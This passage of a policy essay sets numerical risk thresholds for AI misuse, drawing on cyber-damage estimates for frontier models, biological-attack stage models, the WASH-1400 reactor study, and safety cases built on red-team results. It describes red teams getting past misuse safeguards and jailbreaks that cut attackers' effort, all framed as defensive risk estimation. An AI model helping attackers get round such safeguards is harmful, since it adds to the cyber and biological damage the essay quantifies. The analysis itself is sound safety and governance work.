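A simpler approach is to assume a test result and estimate the risk in one scenario, as Righetti did for bioterrorism. Murray and colleagues note that John Halstead and Luca Righetti have also made estimates from hypothetical test results. Halstead and Righetti's study for GovAI is about AI-enabled computer worms, programs that spread from one machine to another by themselves. A single worm can reach a huge number of victims, so the damage depends more on how far it spreads than on how many attacks criminals launch each year. Such a scenario needs fewer inputs than SaferAI's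 models, but it covers only one type of attack and one level of AI ability.

### A common threshold for cyberattacks

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to similar evidence about their models' hacking abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which no earlier model had done. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten tries, and OpenAI applied the safeguards that its framework requires at the High threshold. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

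Anterola and colleagues propose that any model able to complete a specified test should trigger stronger safeguards, whichever company made the model. Testers would choose the software, the number of tries and the computing budget in advance. The budget matters because increasing it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off.

To reduce the role of luck, the proposal requires the lower end of a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval to be above zero, but a model meets this requirement whenever it succeeds at least once. One success in ten tries gives a lower limit of about 0.25%, so a single lucky run would still trigger the safeguards. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would have a 60% chance of failing all ten tries and staying below the threshold. More tries would make such a miss less likely, but would not prevent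 a single lucky run from triggering the safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues also estimate how much damage a model like Mythos Preview could cause. For ten kinds of attack, they calculate

added harm = release multiplier × extra attempts × chance of success × damage per success

and add up the results. The release multiplier describes how easily attackers can use the model, compared with a service open to the public.

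For damage without AI, they use Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on surveys of British businesses and American individuals and on global security spending. It leaves out losses that are harder to measure, such as stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations. By comparison, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.

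The $500 billion total is not broken down by type of attack, so Anterola and colleagues chose values for each type that add up to it. For example, they assume that there are 80 million phishing attempts a year and that AI adds 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of these succeed and each success costs $10,000, AI adds $19.2 billion in damage. The table groups their results for a model open to the public.

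| Type of attack | Damage without AI ($ billions a year) | Added by AI ($ billions a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, simple malware, business fraud and small-business ransomware | 260 | 49.65 |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | 150 | 18.00 |
| Attacks through unknown flaws or suppliers | 60 | 0.24 |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or whole countries | 30 | 0.01 |
| Total | 500 | 67.90 |

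This calculation applies AI's higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If attackers who were already active also reached those rates in the first two groups, the total would be about $164 billion.

### Which results survive changes in the inputs

The next table shows how the release multiplier changes the total. Its last column covers the full range of estimates for damage without AI.

| How the company releases the model | Multiplier | Added harm ($ billions a year) | Range ($ billions a year) |
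|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | 2 | 135.8 | 27.2 to 271.6 |
| Opens the service to the public | 1 | 67.9 | 13.6 to 135.8 |
| Adds safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | 39.3 | 7.9 to 78.7 |
| Admits only vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.63 |
| Uses the model only internally | close to 0 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, the damage threshold for a catastrophe in California's SB 53. They acknowledge that the law's threshold applies to a single incident, while their figures are yearly totals, mostly from small crimes. The added harm from public release exceeds $1 billion at every baseline in the range. Even if defenders used AI to cancel all the added harm from the common attacks in the first group, more than $18 billion would remain.

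This result is robust partly because the $1 billion limit is only 0.2% of the $500 billion in global cybercrime damage, so any AI model that raised damage by more than that would exceed it. The same calculation gives $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5 and $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack. The limit would rule out public release of all three models, so it can't be used to decide what level of hacking ability should require stronger safeguards. The proposed threshold is instead based on the change from no completions to some, and Anterola and colleagues say this threshold would stand even if the damage estimates changed.

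The result for vetted customers is much less certain, because the multipliers are the researchers' assumptions. They assume that vetting cuts the harm from attacks on large companies to 0.9% of its level under public release. If the true figure were 5%, the total for vetted customers would rise from $0.32 billion to $1.05 billion. A company would need to measure how often attackers pass its identity checks, steal customers' accounts or get around its monitoring before relying on this result.

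The figure for large companies also depends on an attack's chance of success. Mythos Preview's test results suggest 60%, but multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives only 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues treat these as two estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. The gap probably arises because the stage values come from SaferAI's ransomware baseline, which describes attackers without AI. Using 8.4% would lower the total only to $52.4 billion, because common attacks account for most of it.

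### Why the biology model has no numerical threshold

Anterola and colleagues also apply the expected-harm equation to biological attacks, but they assign no values to the number of attacks or the harm from each. They focus on the chance of success, which depends on whether each stage is a single necessary step or can be completed in several ways.

Suppose someone attempts a project with three necessary stages, whose success chances are 50%, 20% and 10%. The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. If the last stage has two independent routes, each with a 10% chance, and the person can try both, the chance of passing that stage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, and the overall chance rises to 1.9%. If the person can try only one, the overall chance stays at 1%. If the person can try both but they tend to fail for the same reason, the overall chance is between 1% and 1.9%.

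A model that includes only one of several possible routes can underestimate the risk. Anterola and colleagues think this applies to acquiring and delivering a biological agent, though they say experts still need to judge how interchangeable the routes are.

To turn the model into a threshold, they looked for an indicator that is unsaturated, widely validated and covers the whole path to an attack. No existing indicator meets all three conditions.

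| Indicator | Unsaturated? | Widely validated? | Covers the whole path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long written questions about biological threats | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's trials with expert users | Does not apply | No | Nearly |

The first of these may now be saturated in practice, because the leading models' scores are too close to rank them reliably. The simulated network attack is a better indicator of cyber risk because it tests a complete sequence of steps. But independent researchers had not repeated that test either, and Mythos Preview's six completions suggest that it may soon become saturated.

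Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future threshold for biology. Experts would estimate AI's effect on every stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would apply if, at the simulation's 90th percentile, AI multiplied the chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two. Most of the gain would also have to come from the stages that now stop most attackers, such as acquisition and delivery. Nobody has yet produced the necessary estimates in a form that companies could share.

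The paper justifies this last condition by suggesting that gains at the early stages, where attackers mainly need information, can leave the overall chance unchanged. However, the overall chance is the product of the stages' probabilities, so doubling any one of them doubles it. In the three-stage example, raising the first stage from 50% to 100% lifts the overall chance from 1% to 2%. The first stage has a limited effect only because its probability can't rise further, while raising the third stage from 10% to 100% would multiply the overall chance by ten. A doubling is also a relative uplift, so it limits expected harm only if the other factors in the equation are known.

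### Checking predictions against outcomes

Analysts can test some cyber predictions within a year or so. Suppose a model predicted that AI would double the number of successful ransomware attacks in SaferAI's scenario from 130 a year to 260. If the attacks were independent, chance would rarely move a yearly count of 130 by more than about 22, so analysts with a complete count could tell whether the number had doubled. A similar check for bioterrorism would take centuries because attacks are so rare.

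SaferAI has not yet checked its models against incident data. Such data are incomplete because many victims do not report attacks, and a rise in attacks can have causes other than AI. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by testing single stages of an attack. For example, they could have similar teams attack a simulated network with and without AI, then compare the results with the experts' estimates for the same stages.

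Records could also correct some of Anterola and colleagues' assumptions. Their baseline implies about seven successful attacks a year that each cost at least $3 billion, even without AI. Attacks that large would be hard to miss, so if records showed far fewer, the researchers would have to lower this part of the baseline and either raise another part or reduce the total.

AI's contribution to attacks of this size is much harder to check. Under the same assumptions, a model like Mythos Preview would add about 0.0026 successful attacks a year, or one every 380 years. These attacks would account for only about $10 million of the $67.9 billion in added harm, but their rate would be 26 times a limit of one in 10,000 per year. Analysts could not realistically observe attacks for long enough to confirm or refute this estimate, so for the largest cyberattacks they face nearly the same problem as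 in biology.

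## Setting and applying thresholds when estimates are uncertain

In the 1970s, American nuclear regulators wanted to know the probability of a reactor core meltdown. The country's largest commercial reactors had run for a total of about 300 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without one. By the rule of three, that record showed only that the yearly probability of a meltdown was probably below 1% per reactor. The regulators needed a risk model to estimate the probability more precisely.

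### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its model in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). The analysts traced how small failures could add up to a meltdown, gave each failure a probability and combined the probabilities. The NRC said in its press release that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of a fatal injury from a reactor accident.

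Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC asked seven specialists to review them. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, supported the method but found many faults in how the study had used it. They couldn't tell whether the estimated probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study's uncertainty range, a factor of 5, was too narrow.

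One disputed calculation estimated the chance that three neighboring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If rods fail independently, all three will fail about once in a trillion times. If the other two have a 1% chance of failing when one does, the figure is one in a million. The study took the geometric mean of these two figures, which is one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given one in two million, which is 500 times higher.

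They preferred an estimate based on a real event. During a test at a German reactor, operators had found that the whole shutdown system didn't work. That was one such failure in 659 reactor-years, and with monthly tests a fault would last about two weeks on average before anyone noticed. The chance that the system would be broken when needed was therefore

(1/659) × (2/52) ≈ 0.00006

or about one in 17,000, which was four to five times the study's estimate.

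In January 1979, the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use the estimates to compare designs or identify which kinds of accident mattered most, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. The agency also decided to distribute the study only with the critics' report and its own statement attached. According to an NRC account, a later head of its reactor office recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

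Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and operators who had misread their instruments turned off pumps they needed. Safety work had concentrated on large leaks, but WASH-1400 had found that small ones were a bigger danger. A history by the NRC notes that the study had not identified the exact sequence of events and had examined a different reactor design. WASH-1400 had correctly predicted that the containment building would hold.

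The accident supports the study's ranking of dangers better than its probabilities. WASH-1400 had estimated about one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of a meltdown in 659 reactor-years was about 3%, or 15% at the top of the study's range. This is weak evidence that the estimate was too low, because there was only one accident and only part of the core melted. Robert Budnitz, a member of the review group, said some 40 years later that the study's frequencies were "more or less right". A 1990 study of five plants, which had 15 more years of data, found similar results but somewhat lower risks.

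The NRC did not adopt a general policy of using such estimates more widely until 1995. Under that policy (Federal Register, 1995), the estimates complement engineering rules rather than replace them. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* observes that the method's eventual adoption has made its success seem inevitable in later histories.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

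Models of AI misuse are at about the stage that reactor models had reached in 1975. They combine some good data with a lot of judgment, and their stated uncertainty is probably too low. Experience with reactor models suggests that such a model can reveal neglected dangers even if its estimate of the total risk is unreliable.

However, WASH-1400 did not estimate the risk of sabotage. Lewis and colleagues thought it was right to leave this out because nobody could estimate the probability "with any confidence". Catastrophic misuse of AI also begins with someone's decision to attack, and the attempt rate was by far the most important uncertainty in Righetti's model of bioterrorism. The nuclear precedent is therefore a better argument for estimating how often a safeguard fails than for estimating how many people will try to get past it. Cybercrime is a partial exception because attacks are frequent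 enough to count.

Reactor analysts could also test some predictions on parts of the system. In 50 cases, the method had predicted failure rates to within a factor of four. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that these cases involved simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single part. Researchers who checked one stage of a cyberattack model against experiments would face the same objection when they multiplied the estimates for all the stages together.

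Results did not transfer easily even from one reactor to another. WASH-1400 examined two plants in detail and extended its results to 98 others. Many of those lacked an automatic pump shutoff that cut one of the risks by a factor of ten in one of the two plants it studied. AI systems differ at least as much, since a company can put the same model behind strict filters or release it with none. They also change much faster than those reactors, most of which stayed in use during the 20 years between the study and the NRC's 1995 policy.

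### Median, mean or upper limit

When an uncertain estimate falls partly below a limit and partly above it, whether the model passes depends on which summary of the estimate the company compares with the limit. The table applies three rules to invented estimates of how much an AI model adds to the yearly probability of an attack. The limit is one in 10,000, and the figures are multiples of it, so any value above 1 fails.

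| Estimate of added risk | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably within a factor of 3 of one in 20,000 | 0.5 (pass) | 0.6 (pass) | 1.5 (fail) |
| Probably within a factor of 20 of one in 20,000 | 0.5 (pass) | 2.6 (fail) | 10 (fail) |
| 97% chance of one in a million, 3% chance of one in 100 | 0.01 (pass) | 3.0 (fail) | 0.01 (pass) |

In the first two rows, "probably" means with 90% probability, and the estimates follow a log-normal distribution. The two medians are the same, but the true risk has a 15% chance of exceeding the limit in the first row and a 35% chance in the second.

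The last row might describe a company that is 97% sure its model lacks a dangerous ability. The 95th percentile is usually the strictest rule, but here it does not reflect the 3% chance of a very bad outcome, which accounts for nearly all of the mean.

As with pooled forecasts, the mean suits a limit on expected harm better than the median does. The NRC also starts with the mean when it compares a plant's estimated risk with its numerical guidelines. As the NRC explains in the foreword to its guidance on uncertainty, the guidance covers how uncertainties, including those from simplifications and omissions, could affect that comparison.

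A rule based on the 95th percentile encourages a company to collect more evidence, since a narrower range makes the rule easier to pass. But it also rewards a company for claiming to know more than it does. If its median estimate is one in 20,000, for example, the company passes by saying the estimate is accurate to within a factor of 2, but fails if it admits to a factor of 3.

The mean has the same weakness because it depends on the width of the range. If WASH-1400's factor of 5 marked the ends of a 90% range, the mean was 1.6 times the median, but if the true factor was 50, it was 17 times the median. Whoever sets a threshold therefore has to specify which statistic to compare with it, and someone other than the company should check the range.

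### Adding safeguards without proof of danger

Developers have so far avoided such calculations by adding safeguards when they could no longer show that a model was harmless. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore strengthened its filters and its protection against theft of the model, and called these steps precautionary and provisional. That August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

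This approach makes sense when safeguards are cheap compared with the possible harm. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. If it has, releasing it without safeguards would cause an expected $5 billion in damage a year. Safeguards would prevent 90% of this damage and cost $100 million a year, including the cost to biologists whose legitimate requests the filters block. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.9 × $5 billion, or $900 million a year. The safeguards would be worth adding even if the chance were 3%.

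The decision is harder if the only adequate response is to withhold the model. If withholding it costs society $3 billion a year and prevents all the damage, it is worthwhile only when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 60%. At the higher thresholds, where companies may have to delay or cancel a release, being unable to rule out danger might not justify the cost, so they would need to estimate how likely the danger is.

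A precautionary classification doesn't provide an estimate of the risk, because "we cannot rule it out" is true whether the chance is 5% or 95%. Once a company has classified one model as above a threshold, it will probably classify all its more capable successors the same way, so the classification cannot show how quickly the risk is growing.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that its own thresholds were hard to judge, and it rewrote the higher biological one. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its policy that cyberattack abilities could pose serious risks, but that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the category in the February 2026 version without settling either.

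Even with precise pass marks, whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how its results are scored and combined. On OpenAI's four biology tests, GPT-6 Astra beat two of the pass marks, or three if refusals count as correct answers. It would have been below a threshold that required passing all four tests, but above one that required passing any single test.

Companies can also offer a single model with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A numerical limit would then require a separate estimate of residual risk for each version, because their safeguards, and possibly their users, differ.

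### What the laws require

European and American rules now cover some of these decisions, but they don't set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that the code explicitly calls for risk modeling. Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they can express the result as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". They must also leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty, but the code doesn't specify its size. Each company therefore makes its own estimate and chooses its own limit and margin.

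California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Many frameworks say only that the company "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate". A company that promised to keep the added risk below one in 10,000 a year would be easier to fine than one that promised only to consider the risk, because the state would have a definite commitment to check. The law may therefore discourage companies from adopting numerical thresholds that would make their frameworks easier to enforce.

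New York's RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk by the same amounts of harm as California's law, and neither law limits how probable that harm can be. So one company could accept a yearly probability of one in 100 and another one in a million, and both could say they had dealt with catastrophic risk.

### From red-team results to residual risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes one for a model that could help attackers. The developer hires a red team, a group of testers who try to get past the safeguards, and measures how much work this takes. It then estimates how many real attackers would be willing and able to do that much.

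Suppose that without safeguards a model would add one in 1,000 to the yearly probability of an attack. With safeguards, the red team needs a month of work to get useful help, and experts think that 8% of attackers would persist that long without the company noticing them. If attackers who give up get no help, the model with safeguards adds 0.08 × 0.001, or one in 12,500, which is within a limit of one in 10,000.

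The estimate has to be updated when attackers find new methods. Suppose that four times a year someone publishes a jailbreak that reduces the work to one day, and that 60% of attackers would do that much. If the company takes two weeks to block each one, the safeguards are weak for eight weeks a year. The average share of attackers who get help is then

(8 × 60% + 44 × 8%) / 52 ≈ 16%

and the residual risk is about one in 6,250, which is over the limit. If the company responds within two days, the share is about 9% and the model passes. This assumes that attackers don't simply wait for the next jailbreak. If most of them do, a quick response helps much less.

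Such an argument depends on several claims. The red team must have been as skilled as real attackers, the graders must have recognized useful answers, and the estimate of attackers' persistence must be about right. The company must also notice new jailbreaks, and its fixes must work. If each of these five claims has a 95% chance of being true given that the others are, the chance that all of them are true is

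0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

If ten claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If a company knows only that each claim is 95% likely, and not how the claims are related, the chance that five such claims are all true could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

The remaining doubt can dominate the total risk, as in Strigini's example of new airliners. Suppose that the residual risk is one in 100,000 if the argument is sound and one in 1,000 if it isn't. With 77% confidence, the overall risk is

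0.77 × 0.00001 + 0.23 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00024

or more than twice the limit. To meet the limit, the company would need to be 91% confident in the whole argument, which requires about 98% confidence in each of the five claims.

A second argument could help if it relied on different evidence. For example, the company might show that even people who got past the safeguards would rarely be able to use the answers. If this argument had an 80% chance of being sound and the two were independent, the chance that both were wrong would fall below 5%. If both relied on tests by the same red team, the second argument would add much less.

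Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot replace a risk model. A company can argue convincingly about the scenarios it has chosen without looking for others or estimating likelihood or damage. They recommend building the risk model first and using its results in the safety case.

### Bands instead of exact figures

A company could avoid overstating its precision by putting its estimates into broad bands. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) propose bands that each cover an order of magnitude, so an assessor only has to decide whether a probability is, for example, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. Governments already use a similar system for other dangers. Touzet and colleagues give the example of Britain's National Risk Register, which places threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact.

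Experts can agree on bands more easily, and bands allow comparison between very different risks. But errors still compound when an analyst multiplies the three factors in the risk equation. If each factor could lie anywhere within one band, their product could lie anywhere in a range three bands wide.

Bands also don't remove the need for a decision rule. The estimate in the second row of the table above, one in 400,000 to one in 1,000, spans three bands. The company could choose the middle band, which is below the limit, or the top band, which is above it. A trivial change in an estimate near a boundary could also move a model into a different band.

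### Separating ignorance from chance

A probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, but anywhere from one to four of the six sides could have a star.

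Lohn uses the term Belief for the evidence supporting a claim (here 1/6) and Plausibility for one minus the evidence against it (here 4/6). The gap between them represents ignorance. An expert can express these judgments as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that an event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance.

Two experts could both estimate a 25% chance of catastrophe. One might assign 0.25 to belief that it will happen, 0.75 to disbelief and 0 to uncertainty. The other might assign 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which also gives 25% because a quarter of the evidence favors the event. The first expert thinks a catastrophe is mostly implausible. The second knows almost nothing and gives it a Plausibility (belief plus uncertainty) of 99.7%. A government might respond to the first with safeguards and to the second with more research.

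These terms fit the precautionary decisions of 2025 quite well. A company that has little evidence that its model is dangerous but can't rule it out has a low Belief and a high Plausibility. It could decide to add safeguards whenever the Plausibility of crossing a threshold exceeds, for example, 20%. The same rule applied to Belief would not require safeguards for that model, so the company still has to choose which measure to use.

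Combining evidence from experts who disagree can also give strange results. Suppose one expert, whom a company considers 80% reliable, says that a model has crossed a threshold, and another, whom it considers 75% reliable, says it hasn't. They can't both be right, so the standard method discards the 60% chance that both are reliable and rescales the rest. The result is a 50% Belief that the model has crossed the threshold, a 37.5% Belief that it hasn't, and only 12.5% ignorance, even though the experts contradict each other.

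Lohn is mainly concerned with existential risks from AI, where evidence is scarcest, and thinks ordinary probability often works for cyberattacks, which are common enough for statistics. For biological misuse, it would be useful to ask experts for the strength of the evidence on each side as well as a probability, though their answers would still be subjective.

### Scenarios and insurance models

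Every method described so far can miss a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and costly each would be. The teams would repeat this regularly to think of more catastrophes before they happen.

Insurers often describe losses with a compound Poisson process, in which events occur randomly at an average rate and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. An analyst who used only the record of epidemics caused by terrorists would put the rate at zero. Suppose instead the teams describe one scenario with a yearly probability of one in 2,000 and 100,000 deaths, and another with a probability of one in 100,000 and 10 million deaths. The first adds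 50 expected deaths a year and the second adds 100, so leaving out the rarer scenario would cut the total by two-thirds.

A vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want the underwriters to be independent of the writers. They expect the process to reduce excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because spelling out every step of a story may show that it is very improbable.

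Their main precedent is an American terrorism insurance program that asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, including a radiological bomb in Atlanta. The insurers have a good basis for these estimates because they know what they have insured near the site. But they assume that the attack has happened and don't have to estimate how likely it is. The precedent is therefore stronger for estimating damage than for estimating probability, and underwriters have no more data on AI-assisted epidemics than anyone else.

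### Fixed requirements

Regulators can also require specific protections regardless of the estimated risk. Touzet and colleagues looked at the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries and found that all five combine fixed requirements with probabilistic estimates. An AI regulator might require a developer to have an outside red team test every release, or to block new jailbreaks within two days. Inspectors could check compliance without knowing how many people want to attack.

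Such rules can't show how much risk remains. A company could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model, or spend heavily on protections that make little difference. Nuclear engineers can partly avoid this problem because they understand how the parts of a reactor work and can calculate what a thick wall or a backup pump will withstand. Touzet and colleagues think similar guarantees are hard to give for current AI models, because their internal workings come from training rather than part-by-part design. They recommend more research on AI systems that engineers can prove are safe.

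Stelling and colleagues use a standard that combines the two approaches. When a key risk indicator reaches a certain level, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and the company should pause if they don't. For example, an AI model that passes a biology test might need filters that hold out against a red team for at least a month. A risk model would justify the one-month minimum, but inspectors could enforce it without repeating the calculation.

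### Auditable numbers and false precision

A written calculation lets other people look for its mistakes. Lewis and colleagues explained that the control-rod formula had caused more uproar than other parts of WASH-1400 because its mathematics was so well defined. On more subjective questions, each side said the other was wrong but couldn't prove it. Similarly, a reader can discover that the attempt rate in Righetti's model is 30 times the estimate in its appendix, but nobody could find such an error in a claim that the risk is "acceptable".

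Numbers have this advantage only if people can follow how the analysts got them. Lewis and colleagues called WASH-1400 "inscrutable" and said this had hampered expert review. If an AI company published a final probability but kept its inputs secret, readers would have to trust the company, much as they would if it published only an adjective. Some inputs would be dangerous to publish, so government reviewers or independent experts would have to check them in private.

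The nuclear case also gives good support to the charge of false precision. Most policymakers and members of the public who read any of WASH-1400 read its summary. The summary compared reactors favorably with other dangers and said too little about the uncertainty. It also labeled graphs of early deaths "fatalities", although they left out the fatal cancers that radiation could cause years later. Reviewers asked for a different label, but the study's staff kept the original. A figure of one in five billion probably reassured people more than the evidence justified.

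The NRC responded by telling its staff to mention the wide range of uncertainty whenever they compared the study's overall results with other risks. AI developers could do the same. A company with the second estimate in the table would report a range from one in 400,000 to one in 1,000 and a mean of about one in 3,800, instead of a single figure of one in 20,000.

Estimates are also more reliable for comparing two options than for measuring total risk, which is why the NRC continued to allow such comparisons in 1979. Suppose one set of safeguards stops half of attackers and another stops three-quarters. The second leaves half as much risk as the first, whether there is one serious attempt every two years or one every fifty. A company could choose between them without knowing the attempt rate, if attackers wouldn't respond differently to the two. It would still need the attempt rate to decide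 whether the better set was good enough.
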